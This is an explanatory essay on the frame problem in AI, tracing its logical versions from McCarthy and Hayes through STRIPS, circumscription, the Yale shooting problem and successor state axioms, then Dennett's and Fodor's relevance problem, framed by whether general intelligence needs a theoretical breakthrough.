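# The frame problem and whether general intelligence needs a theoretical breakthrough

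## What the frame problem is

The frame problem, as it arose in early research on artificial intelligence, is how a machine that reasons by logic can work out what an action leaves unchanged. Most actions change a few things and leave nearly everything else as it was. People take it for granted that the rest stays the same, but the machine needs some way to infer it. McCarthy and Hayes named this fairly narrow technical problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). Philosophers later extended the name to the much larger question of how any mind or machine finds the facts that matter to its task without examining everything it knows. Both problems come up in arguments about whether machines can have general intelligence and whether that requires a theoretical breakthrough.

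### The telephone example

McCarthy and Hayes worked in symbolic AI, which reasons by applying explicit rules to stored, sentence-like descriptions of the world. They wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a course of action would reach its goal. In one of their test cases, a man wants to talk to someone, so he looks up the number in the telephone book and dials it. They wrote down seven premises for this case. The man has the phone book, and the other person is listed in it. Anyone who looks up a listed person then knows the number. If someone has a telephone and uses it to dial the number of a person who is at home, the two will talk. The other person is at home, the telephone really is a telephone, and the man has it.

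It does not follow from the premises that the call goes through, although most readers would accept that it does. Under the premises, the man has a telephone before he opens the book. He dials afterwards, and no premise rules out that looking up a number makes telephones vanish or moves the other person out of the house.

The notation makes it clearer why. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could write one out in full, so the program only ever works with some facts about it. A fluent is a fact or quantity that can change from one situation to another, such as whether it is raining in a given place, or the position of a cup. An action leads from one situation to the next, and the expression result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that exists once person p has carried out action σ, starting from situation s. Their rule for opening a safe comes to this:

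at(p, v, s) ∧ has(p, k, s) ∧ fits(k, v) → open(v, result(p, unlock(v, k), s))

The formula means that if person p is at safe v in situation s and has a key k that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p unlocks it with k. This notation is called the situation calculus, and most later work on formal reasoning about actions descends from it.

The situation calculus labels every changeable fact with the situation it belongs to. "He has the telephone in the starting situation" and "he has the telephone in the situation after the lookup" are therefore separate statements, and the first does not imply the second. Deduction yields only what holds in every case the premises allow. These premises allow a case in which opening the phone book destroys the telephone, so they do not prove that he still has it after the lookup.

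McCarthy and Hayes got their proof to work by adding to the rule for looking up a phone number, so that it also guaranteed that the caller keeps what he has and the other person stays where he is. They called the additions "quite ad hoc". The rule about phone books now included clauses about telephones and people's locations, and a longer plan would have needed many more such clauses.

### Counting the axioms

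The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has an example small enough to work right through. An object A is red and stands in the house. There are two rules about what actions do:

- After Paint(x, c), the colour of x is c.
- After Move(x, p), the position of x is p.

Someone paints A blue and then moves it to the garden. After the painting, the first rule makes A blue. After the move, the second rule puts A in the garden. But what colour is it there? The painting rule only covers the situation straight after the painting, and the moving rule only covers position, so the colour of A is now anyone's guess. The two rules leave open that the move changed it. To get the answer that any child would give, the programmer has to add two more formulas:

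- If x had colour c before Move(x, p), it still has colour c afterwards.
- If x was at position p before Paint(x, c), it is still at p afterwards.

These are frame axioms, formulas stating that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. The axiom about moving lets us infer that the object is still blue when it reaches the garden. The axiom about painting isn't needed for this plan, but it would be if the object were moved first and then painted.

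McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, wrote out the same case with several blocks and needed four frame axioms. Moving a block doesn't change any block's colour or the location of the other blocks. Painting a block doesn't move any block or change the colour of the others. So even with two actions and two properties, more formulas describe what stays the same than what changes.

McCarthy and Hayes estimated that n actions and m fluents might require mn such conditions. The real figure is slightly lower, because some actions do change some fluents. A system with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, which is small for a machine that has to deal with ordinary life, has 100,000 pairs. If each action changes ten fluents, rules about effects cover 1,000 of the pairs, and the other 99,000 each need a frame axiom. Adding one more action can then require nearly a thousand new axioms, and adding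 one more fluent up to a hundred. This growth bothered McCarthy in particular, because he wanted systems that could learn facts independently of one another, as a person can hear about a new property and what changes it, and fit that in with the rest.

There are other objections to the axioms besides their number. In a workshop abstract with the same title, McCarthy (1987) argued that human performance shows the axioms must be unnecessary, since people are not conscious of having many of them and do not recite them when describing an action. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, adds that searching through them all would slow a system down badly, and that many of them are true only in some circumstances. For example, if taking block B off block A causes block D to land on block C, the axiom that C stays clear is false.

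The name comes from the coordinate frames of geometry. The idea was to attach fluents to a frame, list the ones that an action changes, and presume that the rest stay the same. McCarthy later thought that "persistence problem" might have been a better name. Minsky's *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* uses "frame" differently, for a data structure representing a stereotyped situation such as a child's birthday party.

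### From logic to relevance

The natural remedy is a general rule that things stay as they are unless something is known to change them, and logicians later found ways to make such a rule precise. But a robot with this rule still needs some way to work out what its action changes.

The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The robot's database stores the cup's location as a sentence, alongside sentences about the room temperature, the configuration of the robot's arms, the date and the colour of the teapot. Once the cup is out, the robot must replace the sentence about the cup's location, but the ones about the temperature and the teapot are still correct. If a spoon was resting in the cup, it has moved too, so the robot must also find and update the sentence about the spoon's location. A simple robot can do this by checking every sentence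 in its database, but a robot with anything like human knowledge would have to check an enormous number of sentences every time it turned a motor.

It is hard to tell the robot to consider only what is relevant, because relevance depends on the job. If the robot takes a cup out of the cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup can now go under the teapot. If it takes the cup out to clean the cupboard, the bare patch of shelf where the cup stood matters instead.

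The problem also arises in everyday examples. *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980), a set of working notes from McCarthy's files, describes a man called Pat who goes from Palo Alto to Boston. Whether his wife, car and clothes went with him depends on whether he is moving there or taking a trip. Richmond Thomason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), points out that $20 in a wallet in someone's pocket will still be there when he gets to the store, while $20 left on the counter as he shops may well not be. As in 1969, the question is what stays the same, but answering it here takes knowledge of households and other shoppers that no tidy list of actions and fluents contains.

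Philosophers then took up the problem. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett borrowed Hayes's phrase "the whole pudding" for the wide version and apologised for appropriating the term. Jerry Fodor argued that we can't limit in advance what might turn out to be relevant.

The name "frame problem" now covers two problems. The logical frame problem is how to state in formal logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. The relevance problem is how a system finds what matters to its task without examining everything it knows. The logical problem can be solved without solving the relevance problem. A programmer could type in all 99,000 axioms, and the proofs would be correct, but the robot would still have to search the axioms for the few that apply to the cup. A machine that stores no sentences and proves nothing needs no frame axioms, but it still has to take account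 of the spoon and ignore the date.

McCarthy and Hayes nearly anticipated this when they divided intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world, and a heuristic part, which uses the representation to solve problems. Their paper dealt only with the epistemological part, while much of the relevance problem falls in the heuristic part. They did partly see the problem, though. After fixing their telephone proof, they listed ways the call could still fail: the page might be missing from the phone book, the caller might be blind, or the phone system might be out of order. They remarked that one can think of as many further difficulties as one likes.

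Some researchers object to grouping the two problems together. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophers' objections "merely superficially related" to the original problem, and reports that AI researchers, including Hayes, protested that there was no connection. Thomason complains that the broad reading loses contact with the real logical problems. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that the frame problem is not "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would not require overcoming nearly every obstacle to human-level intelligence. That seems right for the logical frame problem, but the relevance problem is a much better candidate for the label.

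The broad reading has become common outside logic anyway. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) describes the frame problem as an AI's inability to tell important factors from unimportant ones by itself, and treats it as an open obstacle to general intelligence. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) poses it as a written prompt to large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer, reason and act. When someone says the frame problem is solved or unsolved, it helps to check which reading they mean.

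### General intelligence, scaling and breakthroughs

General intelligence, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is roughly the ability to do the whole range of human cognitive tasks, though there is no universally accepted definition. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who came up with it independently in 2001. Writing from Google DeepMind, they propose testing a system on ten cognitive faculties, from perception to social cognition, and comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They also use ten components, but their list differs in including speed, among other things. Burnell and colleagues measure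 speed separately, so a very slow machine might pass their test and fail the one in *A Definition of AGI*.

More important here, both definitions describe what a system can do and leave open how it does it. McCarthy and Hayes considered such a definition but decided against it. They required an intelligent entity to have an adequate model of the world, including its own goals and mental processes, and to be clever enough to answer a wide variety of questions from that model, gather more information and act when necessary. A machine could count as generally intelligent on performance alone even if nobody knew how it finds what is relevant, but a definition that requires particular inner workings can't be applied without examining them.

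Scaling means improving AI by adding computing power, data and model size to existing methods. McCarthy did not believe it would produce human-level AI. In a set of slides, he said that another 1,000-fold increase in computer speed would not bring it about, nor would more hand-written axioms or bigger neural nets, and that the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) reported that most AI researchers agreed, and concluded that nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would arrive.

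Here, "breakthrough" means a new idea that more scaling would not supply. It could be a theory that explains how minds or machines find what matters, or a method of building machines that works whether or not anyone can explain why. McCarthy and Hayes discussed a method without a theory in their 1969 paper. They allowed that one might get artificial intelligence "without having to understand it", by simulating natural selection and letting programs mutate in a demanding environment. They thought this was dangerous because designers might lose control of a program whose intelligence they could not explain. They preferred to understand intelligence first, and expected that route to succeed sooner.

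The question in dispute, then, is whether a machine with general intelligence has to wait for a breakthrough of either kind, or whether scaling the methods people already have will get there. There are five main views, and they disagree partly about what the frame problem was in the first place:

- Many logicians in AI regard it as a technical problem in logic which they have more or less solved, and which need not hold up anything else.
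- Fodor and philosophers sympathetic to him think the logic was never the hard part, and that nobody can explain how a mind finds what is relevant.
- Hubert Dreyfus and his followers blame the stored descriptions, because in their view intelligence rests on skill and a body, and a machine built out of sentences has created its own difficulty.
- Others expect learning from data to remove the problem, since a trained network can pick up from examples what matters and what stays the same, without anyone having to write it down.
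- Still others, with McCarthy as an early example, believe that general intelligence needs new ideas which neither more computing power nor more data will provide.

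## The view that it was a problem in logic and has been solved

Many of the logicians who worked on the frame problem regard it as a problem about how to write formulas, and think they have mostly solved it. They wanted to express in logic the general rule that things stay as they are unless something is known to change them, which they call the common-sense law of inertia. This took more than twenty years, even though the rule is easy to state in English.

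The obstacle is that classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Mathematicians want this, since a theorem should still hold after someone proves another one. But inertia has exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Moving an object doesn't normally change its colour, but it does in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, where someone moves the object into a pot of paint.

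Suppose a programmer has written a rule that moving never changes an object's colour. Adding the fact that a red object turns blue when it is moved into a pot of blue paint produces a contradiction rather than overriding the rule. Once the object is moved into the pot, the program can conclude that it is both red all over and blue all over, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The programmer could write instead that moving doesn't change colour unless the object lands in paint. But then the program has to prove that there is no paint at the destination, and rule out every other exception that someone thinks of, before it can conclude anything about colour.

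People rely on rules of this kind all the time. Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), give the example of someone who usually meets his advisor on Thursday afternoons. He can't deduce that they will meet next Thursday, because he can't prove that next Thursday will be typical. He expects the meeting anyway, and stops expecting it if he hears that the advisor will be out of town. A logic in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion in this way is called non-monotonic.

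### STRIPS and sleeping dogs

Programmers found a way around the problem well before logicians did. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a planner for a Stanford Research Institute robot that moved around and pushed boxes. Fikes and Nilsson published the better-known version in 1971 under the same title. An earlier planner by Cordell Green had treated a whole plan as a theorem to prove. It needed an explicit axiom that objects stay put when the robot moves, and after every imagined trip it might have to prove again that a box had not moved.

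STRIPS describes each action by a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. For pushing a box from x to y they come to this:

- Precondition: the box is at x and the robot is at x.
- Delete: the box is at x; the robot is at x.
- Add: the box is at y; the robot is at y.

To find the result of a push, the program takes its current list of facts, crosses out the ones to delete and writes in the ones to add. Other facts on the list, such as a second box at z and an open door, stay on it. STRIPS uses theorem proving only within a single list, to check whether an action is possible or whether the goal holds. McCarthy wrote in his notes on the program, *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (1985), that as he understood it, the preconditions were simple enough to check without much theorem proving. The step from one list to the next happens outside the logic, so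 there are no frame axioms.

Drew McDermott later called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which a program updates what has changed and leaves everything else alone. He defended it in a 1987 paper, arguing that AI was innocent of the frame problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most symbolic AI programs use some variant of it. The robot with the teacup would update the facts about the cup and the cupboard and ignore any spoon, so it would sometimes be wrong about the spoon. McDermott replied that people also fail to foresee the consequences of their actions, even when they have all the information they need, as they do when learning chess.

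That is a fair defence of a working program, but it overlooks, among other things, that some facts depend on others. If box 1 is at a certain spot and box 2 is just beside it, the program may work out that the boxes are next to each other and add that to its list. Pushing box 1 away makes this false, although nobody put "next to" on the delete list for pushing. Nilsson and Fikes dealt with this by storing each derived fact with the basic facts behind it, and checking that the basic facts were still true before using the derived one. This works if someone has decided which facts are basic and has listed all the basic facts that each action makes false.

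The other gap bothered logicians more. STRIPS gets the right answers by leaving the rest of the list alone if the rest of the world has stayed the same, but it doesn't state that assumption, so nobody can reason about when it holds. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, adds that such planners suit only problems where the machine can have complete information about the world. McCarthy and others wanted to state the law of inertia in the logic itself, where it could also work with partial knowledge.

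### Circumscription

McCarthy's proposal was to let the exceptions go unlisted and assume that there are as few of them as possible. He introduced a predicate Ab, for "abnormal", and wrote the law of inertia like this:

holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → holds(f, result(e, s))

If fact f holds in situation s, and f isn't abnormal with respect to event e in that situation, then f still holds after e. A fact is abnormal with respect to an event if the event makes it stop being true. Being awake, for instance, is abnormal with respect to falling asleep.

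This formula covers every action and every fluent, but on its own it's useless, because a program can't apply it without first proving that the fact isn't abnormal. Writing out all those proofs would bring the frame axioms back. McCarthy's technique of circumscription supplies the missing step by accepting whatever is true in all the minimal models of the axioms. A model is a complete way for things to be that makes all the axioms true. It is minimal if no other model that differs only in what counts as abnormal has just some of its abnormalities.

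The result is non-monotonic in the way that inertia requires. With no axiom about paint pots, the minimal models contain no abnormal changes of colour, so an object keeps its colour when it moves. The programmer can add an axiom that moving an object into paint is abnormal with respect to its colour, without editing the law of inertia. The conclusion that the object keeps its colour then no longer follows for moves into paint, but it still follows in all other cases.

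McCarthy tried this on a world of blocks that a program could move and paint. He hoped that in every minimal model the blocks would keep their colours when moved and their places when painted. Lifschitz recalls in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (2015) that in some minimal models they did not. Hanks and McDermott showed why with a much simpler example.

### The Yale shooting problem

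Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a person with it. Hanks and McDermott gave four axioms:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After a loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and the shot is abnormal with respect to his being alive.
4. The law of inertia holds, in the form given above.

The question is whether the victim is dead at the end. The problem is named after Yale, where both authors worked. In later versions the victim, sometimes a turkey, is called Fred.

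We can reason forwards from the start of the story. No axiom makes loading a gun abnormal with respect to being alive, so we assume it's normal. The person is then alive after the loading, and the gun is loaded. No axiom makes waiting abnormal with respect to anything, so after the wait he's still alive and the gun is still loaded. Axiom 3 applies to the shot, which is therefore abnormal with respect to his being alive. He dies, and the story contains only this one abnormality.

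We can also reason backwards from the end, assuming that the shot is normal with respect to the person's being alive. By axiom 3, shooting with a loaded gun would have been abnormal, so the gun wasn't loaded at the time of the shot. But it was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, which makes the wait abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. In this story the person survives, and there is again one abnormality.

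| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shot kills him | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | the shot ends his life |
| The gun unloads itself | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | the wait unloads the gun |

Both models are minimal. After the wait, the gun is either loaded, in which case the shot is abnormal, or unloaded, in which case the wait was abnormal. Every model therefore contains at least one of these abnormalities, and a model with only one can't be reduced further. Circumscription ranks one model above another only if the first model's abnormalities are a proper subset of the second's. Here the only abnormality in one model is that the shot ends his life, and the only one in the other is that the wait unloads the gun, so neither set contains the other. Counting abnormalities wouldn't help,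 since each model has exactly one.

Circumscription therefore implies only what is true in both models: the gun is loaded after the loading, the person is alive until the shot, and after the shot he is alive or dead. It gives no reason to prefer the obvious answer to one in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, even though no axiom connects waiting with unloading.

Logicians already knew that default rules could conflict. A standard example was Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't, the two rules disagree about whether Nixon was a pacifist, and it's right to draw no conclusion. The shooting story has just one default rule, that things are normal, but it conflicts with itself because assuming that either the wait or the shot was normal makes the other abnormal.

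Changing the logic didn't help. Raymond Reiter had proposed a default logic in 1980, with rules of the form "if you believe A, and B is consistent with what you believe, then believe C". Hanks and McDermott replaced circumscription with a default rule that a fact isn't abnormal if it's consistent to assume that it isn't, and got the same two outcomes. They also got both outcomes in a non-monotonic logic that McDermott had helped to invent, and with a different notation for time.

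People obviously prefer the story in which the shot kills him, because it puts the abnormality as late as possible. Yoav Shoham built a logic around this preference, which he called chronological minimality, and Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that a programmer could make it minimise earlier abnormalities first. Both give the right answer for the shooting. Hanks and McDermott were unimpressed. Circumscription had been attractive because a simple addition to logic, the same for every problem, would give the right conclusions. Now somebody had to know the right conclusions already and then look for a preference that produced them. As they put it, "the criteria are justifying the axiom rather than the other way around." The preference is also sometimes wrong. If several years pass between the wait and the shot, it's quite reasonable to think that the gun is no longer loaded.

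I think this complaint went further than the technical result. Researchers soon found plenty of ways to get the right answer about the gun, but they designed each one already knowing what that answer was.

### Successor state axioms

Some logicians went back to classical logic and listed, for each fact, everything that could change it, instead of listing what each action leaves alone. Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1990), which builds on work by Andrew Haas, describes a room that contains a man, a robot and a cat. The man walks across the room, and the robot carries a box with the cat in it from one place to another. The cat could have changed colour only if the man or the robot had painted or dyed it. They did neither, so it hasn't changed colour. This argument needs one axiom about colour, rather than separate axioms saying that walking and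 carrying don't change it.

Schubert called such axioms explanation closure, because they give a complete set of possible explanations for a change. He thought they were natural for reasons unrelated to the frame problem. If asked why the grass is wet, most people will suggest rain, a sprinkler, dew or melted snow, and there are few other likely explanations.

Explanation closure also avoids a strange result that minimisation can give. Suppose a robot drops something, and its program includes the rule that fragile things break when dropped but no information about whether this thing is fragile. Minimising abnormal changes leads to the conclusion that it didn't break, and therefore that it wasn't fragile. An axiom that things break only if somebody drops them correctly leaves both questions open.

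In 1991 Reiter turned this idea into a general recipe. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, set it out step by step. First the programmer writes down the effects of every action. For each fluent, he then collects all the ways in which it can become true into one formula and all the ways in which it can become false into another. He assumes that both collections are complete. Provided that no action makes the fluent true and false at once, everything then fits into one formula, the successor state axiom. For the colour of an object, where painting is the only thing that affects it, the axiom is:

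Colour(x, c, result(a, s)) ≡ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ [Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (a = Paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c)]

- The left side means that object x has colour c after someone does action a in situation s.
- The sign ≡ means "if and only if", so the right side has to cover every way in which that can come about.
- The part before ∨, which means "or", is the case where the action was painting x with colour c.
- The part in square brackets is the case where x already had colour c and the action was not painting it some other colour d.

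In the earlier example, object A was painted blue and then moved to the garden. To find its colour there, we replace a with Move(A, Garden). Moving isn't painting, so the part before "or" is false and the condition in brackets that A wasn't repainted is true. A was blue before the move, so it's still blue in the garden. This inference depends on Move not being another name for Paint, which follows from a standard set of axioms stating that actions with different names are different actions.

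The saving comes from the letter a, which stands for any action. The one formula covers moving, opening doors, using the telephone and, in an example from Brachman and Levesque, electing a new prime minister of Canada.

Other fluents have longer axioms of the same form. In Brachman and Levesque's main example, an object is broken after an action if and only if at least one of three conditions holds: it was fragile and the action was dropping it, the action was a bomb exploding next to it, or it was already broken and the action wasn't repairing it.

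For the system with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, Reiter's method needs 1,000 successor state axioms, one per fluent, and 100 precondition axioms, one per action. The total is 1,100, compared with nearly 100,000 frame axioms. The method also needs axioms stating that different action names refer to different actions. With one axiom for each pair, 100 actions need 4,950 of these, but they all have the same form, so a program can generate them.

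Having only 1,000 axioms is a real saving because they aren't enormously long. The length of a successor state axiom depends on how many actions affect its fluent. If each action changes ten fluents, there are 1,000 cases of an action changing a fluent, so each axiom mentions one action on average. Adding a new action now takes one precondition axiom and additions to about ten existing formulas, where it used to take almost a thousand frame axioms.

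The axiom works in classical logic because it has no open-ended exceptions, which classical logic can't express. The words "if and only if" make its list of exceptions complete. If the programmer later learns that objects also change colour when someone moves them into a pot of paint, he can't simply add that fact, because it would contradict the axiom. He has to replace the axiom with a longer one. Conclusions still get withdrawn, but the programmer withdraws them by changing the axiom, so the logic stays monotonic.

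### What "sometimes" concedes

Reiter's 1991 paper "The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus: A Simple Solution (Sometimes)" presents a solution whose basic version assumes that actions happen one at a time, that each has a definite outcome, and that nothing changes except through an action the programmer has named. It doesn't cover a coin toss or a robot that drops something while it walks. Three further difficulties each have their own name and literature.

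The ramification problem is how to handle indirect effects. Putting a newspaper over the only air vent in a room makes the room stuffy, but one wouldn't normally list stuffiness as an effect of putting down newspapers. Thielscher uses a version of the shooting example with a turkey. A walking turkey can't be dead, so shooting it also stops it walking. One could add "stops the turkey walking" to the effects of shooting, then "stops it gobbling", and so on, but it would be better to state once that dead turkeys don't walk and derive the indirect effect from that rule.

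*A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (McIlraith, 1997) uses a power plant to show that this is harder than it sounds. If the power supply and the pump both work, and the pump is on, water flows into the pipe that feeds the boiler. When an operator switches the pump on, the sensible conclusion is that water flows. But a rule of changing as little as possible allows two other outcomes, in which either the power supply or the pump fails at that moment and no water flows. All three outcomes satisfy the rule because only one thing changes besides the switch in each, which is the same problem as with the self-unloading gun.

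McIlraith's remedy is to read the rule in only one direction, as a statement of what makes water flow. A program should not use it backwards to infer that a pump has broken. She gives a procedure that builds such rules into successor state axioms, so that switching on a working pump counts as one of the ways water can start to flow. The procedure works for a restricted class of systems, roughly those in which facts don't depend on one another in a circle, and her title also includes the qualifier "sometimes".

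The qualification problem is about what an action needs in order to work. Turning the key starts the car, provided that the battery isn't flat, there is petrol in the tank, nobody has stolen the engine, and so on without end. McCarthy and Hayes ran into this with their telephone call. Under Brachman and Levesque's precondition axiom, a robot can pick up an object if and only if the robot is holding nothing, the object isn't heavy and the robot is next to it. By that axiom, a robot could pick up a cup glued to the shelf. *The History of the Frame Problem* notes that default reasoning, such as circumscription, can get round this. The program assumes that the car will start unless it knows of something wrong, but someone still has to tell it what would count as wrong.

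Thielscher separates the representational frame problem, the effort of writing down what doesn't change, from the inferential frame problem, the effort of working it out. Successor state axioms deal with the first, but applying them still takes computation. In his example, a man pours milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies of poisoning. He had no chance to poison the tea beforehand, so the poison was in the milk. To prove this, a program has to establish that the aunt was alive when she drank. It starts with the fact that she was alive before the pouring, so it has to apply the axiom about being alive to the pouring and conclude that she survived it. It has to do the same for every fact it will need later, at every step in between. A plan of 50 steps that relies on 20 such facts takes up to 1,000 applications, and nearly all of them confirm that a fact hasn't changed.

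Thielscher's solution is to treat the whole state of the world as a single object in the logic. At the start of the murder, the state is

Alive(Nephew) ∘ Alive(Aunt) ∘ z

where ∘ joins facts together and z stands for everything else that holds, known or unknown. The only restriction on z is that it doesn't include poisoned tea. If the milk is poisoned, the effect of pouring it is

State(result(pour, s)) = State(s) ∘ Poisoned(Tea)

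The new state is the whole old state, including z, with one fact added. When an action makes a fact false, the equation removes that fact from the state in a similar way. In effect, these are the add and delete lists of STRIPS, but expressed in classical logic and able to work with incomplete information. Thielscher proved that his axioms give essentially the same conclusions as Reiter's. Schubert had already argued in 1990 that, given explanation closure, the sleeping dog strategy programmers had been using is sound in ordinary logic.

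This method also has a drawback, because an action whose effects depend on the circumstances needs a separate axiom for each combination of effects. Ten independent effects could require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, axioms for one action. Thielscher accepts this on the grounds that most actions have few effects. Detonating a bomb that destroys everything near it has no fixed number of effects, and for such actions his method still avoids frame axioms but no longer reduces the amount of inference.

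### The case that it is settled

Lifschitz presents the later history as vindicating an idea that nearly everyone had dismissed. Reiter's 1980 paper contained a "frame default": if a person is in the room now, and it's consistent to assume that she will be there after the next action, conclude that she will be. Nobody tried it on a real example for years, and then the Yale shooting problem seemed to rule out any approach of this kind. But Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott had tested a default about abnormality, not the frame default.

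In 1987 Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux noticed that the programming language Prolog already behaved a lot like Reiter's logic. Prolog treats "not p" as established if it fails to prove p, which is close to assuming something when there is no evidence against it. Lifschitz gives a six-line example in which Alice is in the room, Bob is outside, and Bob then enters. A query for who is in the room afterwards returns both Bob and Alice, even though the program has no frame axiom about how Bob's arrival affects Alice.

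Rules in such programs run in one direction, which prevents the story in which the gun unloads itself. In classical logic, "if the gun is loaded, the shot kills him" also implies that if the shot doesn't kill him, the gun wasn't loaded. The story depends on that reverse inference. As a program rule, the statement only leads from a loaded gun to a death. After the wait, the gun stays loaded unless some rule shows that it's unloaded, and no rule does, so the only outcome is that the shot kills him. Later software, known as answer set solvers, could handle such programs more generally and make plans with them.

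By 2001 a version of the frame default was part of the RCS Advisor, a program that checked whether the crew could still manoeuvre the Space Shuttle when several parts of its control system had failed. One of its rules was, in effect, that a signal on a wire stays there unless there is reason to think otherwise. The programmers chose defaults over explanation closure because of ramifications, the indirect effects of an action. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position, and the other changes follow from rules about how the system works. Defaults let the programmers write the direct effect and those rules separately, which Lifschitz notes isn't straightforward with explanation closure.

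Murray Shanahan, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the frame problem and the 1997 book *Solving the Frame Problem*, reaches the same conclusion more cautiously. A full solution has to handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. Several solutions now do this well enough for research in logic-based AI. He calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved" and says it is no longer a serious obstacle even for people who work strictly in logic.

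This view seems right to me as far as the logical frame problem goes. There are now several ways to do without frame axioms. Some work only for certain kinds of system, but so do most engineering methods, and the one on the shuttle was used for serious work.

### What a person has to supply

All of these methods start from a list of effects that somebody has already written. Brachman and Levesque begin by supposing that the person building the system has written down all the effects. Thielscher calls the completeness of that list fundamental to any attempt at the frame problem. In the system with 100 actions, the list has 1,000 entries. Reiter found a way to derive the other 99,000 from them, but he didn't offer a way to get the first 1,000.

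The person supplies more than the list. In McIlraith's power plant, someone who understands pumps decides which way round to write the rule, and the procedure relies on that choice. In Schubert's room, someone has decided that only the man, the robot and the cat need considering. Schubert thought his method might reach its limit in larger worlds, because he had no uniform way of deciding which agents can affect which facts. Even "next to" caused trouble, because it is hard to write axioms that capture every change in what is next to what when a robot carries a box across a crowded room. If the axioms miss a change, a method that assumes they are complete will wrongly conclude that two things are still side by side.

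Someone also has to choose the fluents. Shanahan accepts that the law of inertia, the assumption that most things stay the same when an action happens, depends on the right choice of objects and predicates. Schubert remarks that Fodor seems to want a guarantee that such a choice exists and a procedure for a machine to find it, while most AI researchers take a more practical view.

The practical view was good enough for the shuttle because engineers had designed the control system and could say what each switch and wire did. Nobody has a comparable description of a kitchen, so a robot there would have to work out for itself that cups sometimes have spoons in them, and that this matters when it picks up a cup but not when it counts the cups.

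## The view that nobody can explain how minds find what is relevant

Philosophers who hold this view mostly accept the logic, but they are concerned about everything the programmer had to supply. A mind has to pick out the few relevant facts from everything it knows without a programmer's help, and these philosophers think nobody can explain how it does this. Dennett introduced the difficulty with a story about three robots.

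### Three robots and a bomb

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the room and the key, and works out that the battery is on a wagon. It then performs PULLOUT(Wagon, Room, t), which brings out the wagon with the battery on it. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had this fact in its memory but did not infer that the bomb would come out with the battery. Dennett blames the assumption behind STRIPS that an action changes only what its description lists.

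The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before performing it. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. These conclusions are correct, but there are endless correct conclusions about moving a wagon. A machine that draws them in no particular order will probably run out of time before it draws one about the bomb.

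The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off. The robot has to derive and examine each implication before labeling it, so the labels save no work. Dennett quotes a similar complaint from Minsky about logic in general. Axioms only permit more conclusions, so a programmer who adds axioms about relevance still gets all the unwanted theorems, along with new theorems stating that the unwanted ones are irrelevant.

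Dennett concluded that a robot needs to ignore most of what it knows without examining it first. People seem to do this all the time. When Dennett makes himself a turkey sandwich at midnight, he knows that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest, but he doesn't think about either. Yet he would be surprised to find the beer glass glued to the shelf, so he must have expected it to come away in his hand. His knowledge of glasses therefore affected his plan even though he never consciously considered it.

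Dennett distinguishes R1D1's problem from the old problem of induction, which is how to justify beliefs about the future from past experience. He asks us to suppose that R1D1 already has perfect predictions. It knows that the wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864, that there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. It still has to find the prediction about the bomb among all the others before the bomb goes off.

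### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor turned this difficulty into an argument about theories of the mind, which he developed in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), a 1987 essay and *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He divided the mind into two parts. Dietrich and Fields (1995) explain in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis* that he treated the senses as modules, each like a special-purpose computer with its own small database. A module can't use knowledge held elsewhere in the mind, which is why one of two equal lines in a visual illusion still looks longer after someone has measured both. Modules have little trouble finding what is relevant because they have so little information to search.

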